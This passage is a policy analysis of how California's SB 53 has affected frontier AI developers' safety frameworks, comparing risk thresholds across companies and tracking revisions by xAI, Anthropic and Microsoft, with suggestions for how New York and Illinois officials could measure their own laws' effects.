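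Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It sets risk tiers for each and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Its list of dangers is in some ways broader than the voluntary policy's, whose thresholds don't cover cyberattacks or manipulation. Stelling and colleagues still scored the voluntary policy, version 2.2, because they considered it the more comprehensive of the two.

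The frameworks are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they define risk tiers and thresholds differently, test models at different intervals and differ on how far their mitigations go. METR's extracts show these differences in the thresholds for biological weapons. In late 2025, OpenAI's "High" threshold was about meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was about extra expected harm "at severe scale" from people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could meet Microsoft's by helping someone with a science education make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one. A model might cross one of these thresholds but not another, so the company that reports a crossing doesn't necessarily have the more dangerous model. SB 53 requires each company to describe its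 thresholds but doesn't require a common baseline.

The record so far doesn't support Anthropic's prediction that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. It also doesn't support a similar claim by TensorFeed, a website that covers AI, that a lab "cannot quietly walk back" the new compliance documents.

The clearest counterexample is xAI. On June 30 it published a revision of its framework with 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The previous version made release conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version replaced this numerical threshold with a general judgement about whether the risks are acceptable. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement from xAI explaining the revision. If xAI is a large frontier developer under the law and the change was material, the law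 required it to justify the change publicly.

Anthropic has explained its changes but made them hard to check. The changelog for its compliance framework records revisions to risk tiers or thresholds in March, June and July. In one entry, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but doesn't say whether it raised or lowered the threshold. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't compare the texts there. SB 53's disclosure section does not expressly require developers to keep old versions public, though a one-sentence amendment could add that requirement.

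The law may even have lowered one standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. Both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice call for a review at least once a year. This is one small commitment at one company, but it shows how a legal minimum can become the norm. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring developers to explain any change from a stricter practice to the legal minimum.

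### Separating the law's effect from everything else

Comparing revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, does little to show whether disclosures are improving. Among revisions that came with an explanation, the share of material changes that companies failed to identify clearly rose from 60% to 67%. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. The first comparison uses only three revisions from before the law took effect and five from after, by different sets of companies. One of the later five was to Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its SB 53 document, and another was by Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover.

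European rules changed over the same period. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers, draws mainly on the EU Code and only secondarily on SB 53. Anthropic's compliance framework covers the same four risks that the Code lists as its main ones. One of these, harmful manipulation, is not part of California's definition of catastrophic risk, so European rules are the more likely reason Anthropic included it. Competition, the US government's interventions in June and the summer's security incidents could also have affected what companies promised.

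Internal use is a good place to start looking for SB 53's own effect, because the law specifically requires developers to describe how they manage risks from models they haven't released. When METR updated its template in November 2025 to take account of SB 53, it added a section on internal-use risk reports. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to internal deployment. Attributing a change like that to SB 53 would require showing that the company made it after the law passed and that the EU Code didn't already call for it. Some effects will stay hidden because developers send their regular summaries of internal risk to the state in confidence.

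Nobody can say what developers would have published in 2026 without the law. It applies to them wherever they are based, as long as they operate in California, so no comparable group is exempt. Without the law, they might have weakened their frameworks further or stopped updating them. The law may also have made them more cautious about making specific promises.

State officials in New York and Illinois could learn more from their laws than anyone has from California's if they save every framework and recent transparency report before each law takes effect and score them against a fixed list. They should also record what each company had already promised elsewhere. Without saved copies, they will have to reconstruct the old versions from web archives, as Zhu did for 14 of the documents in the collection.
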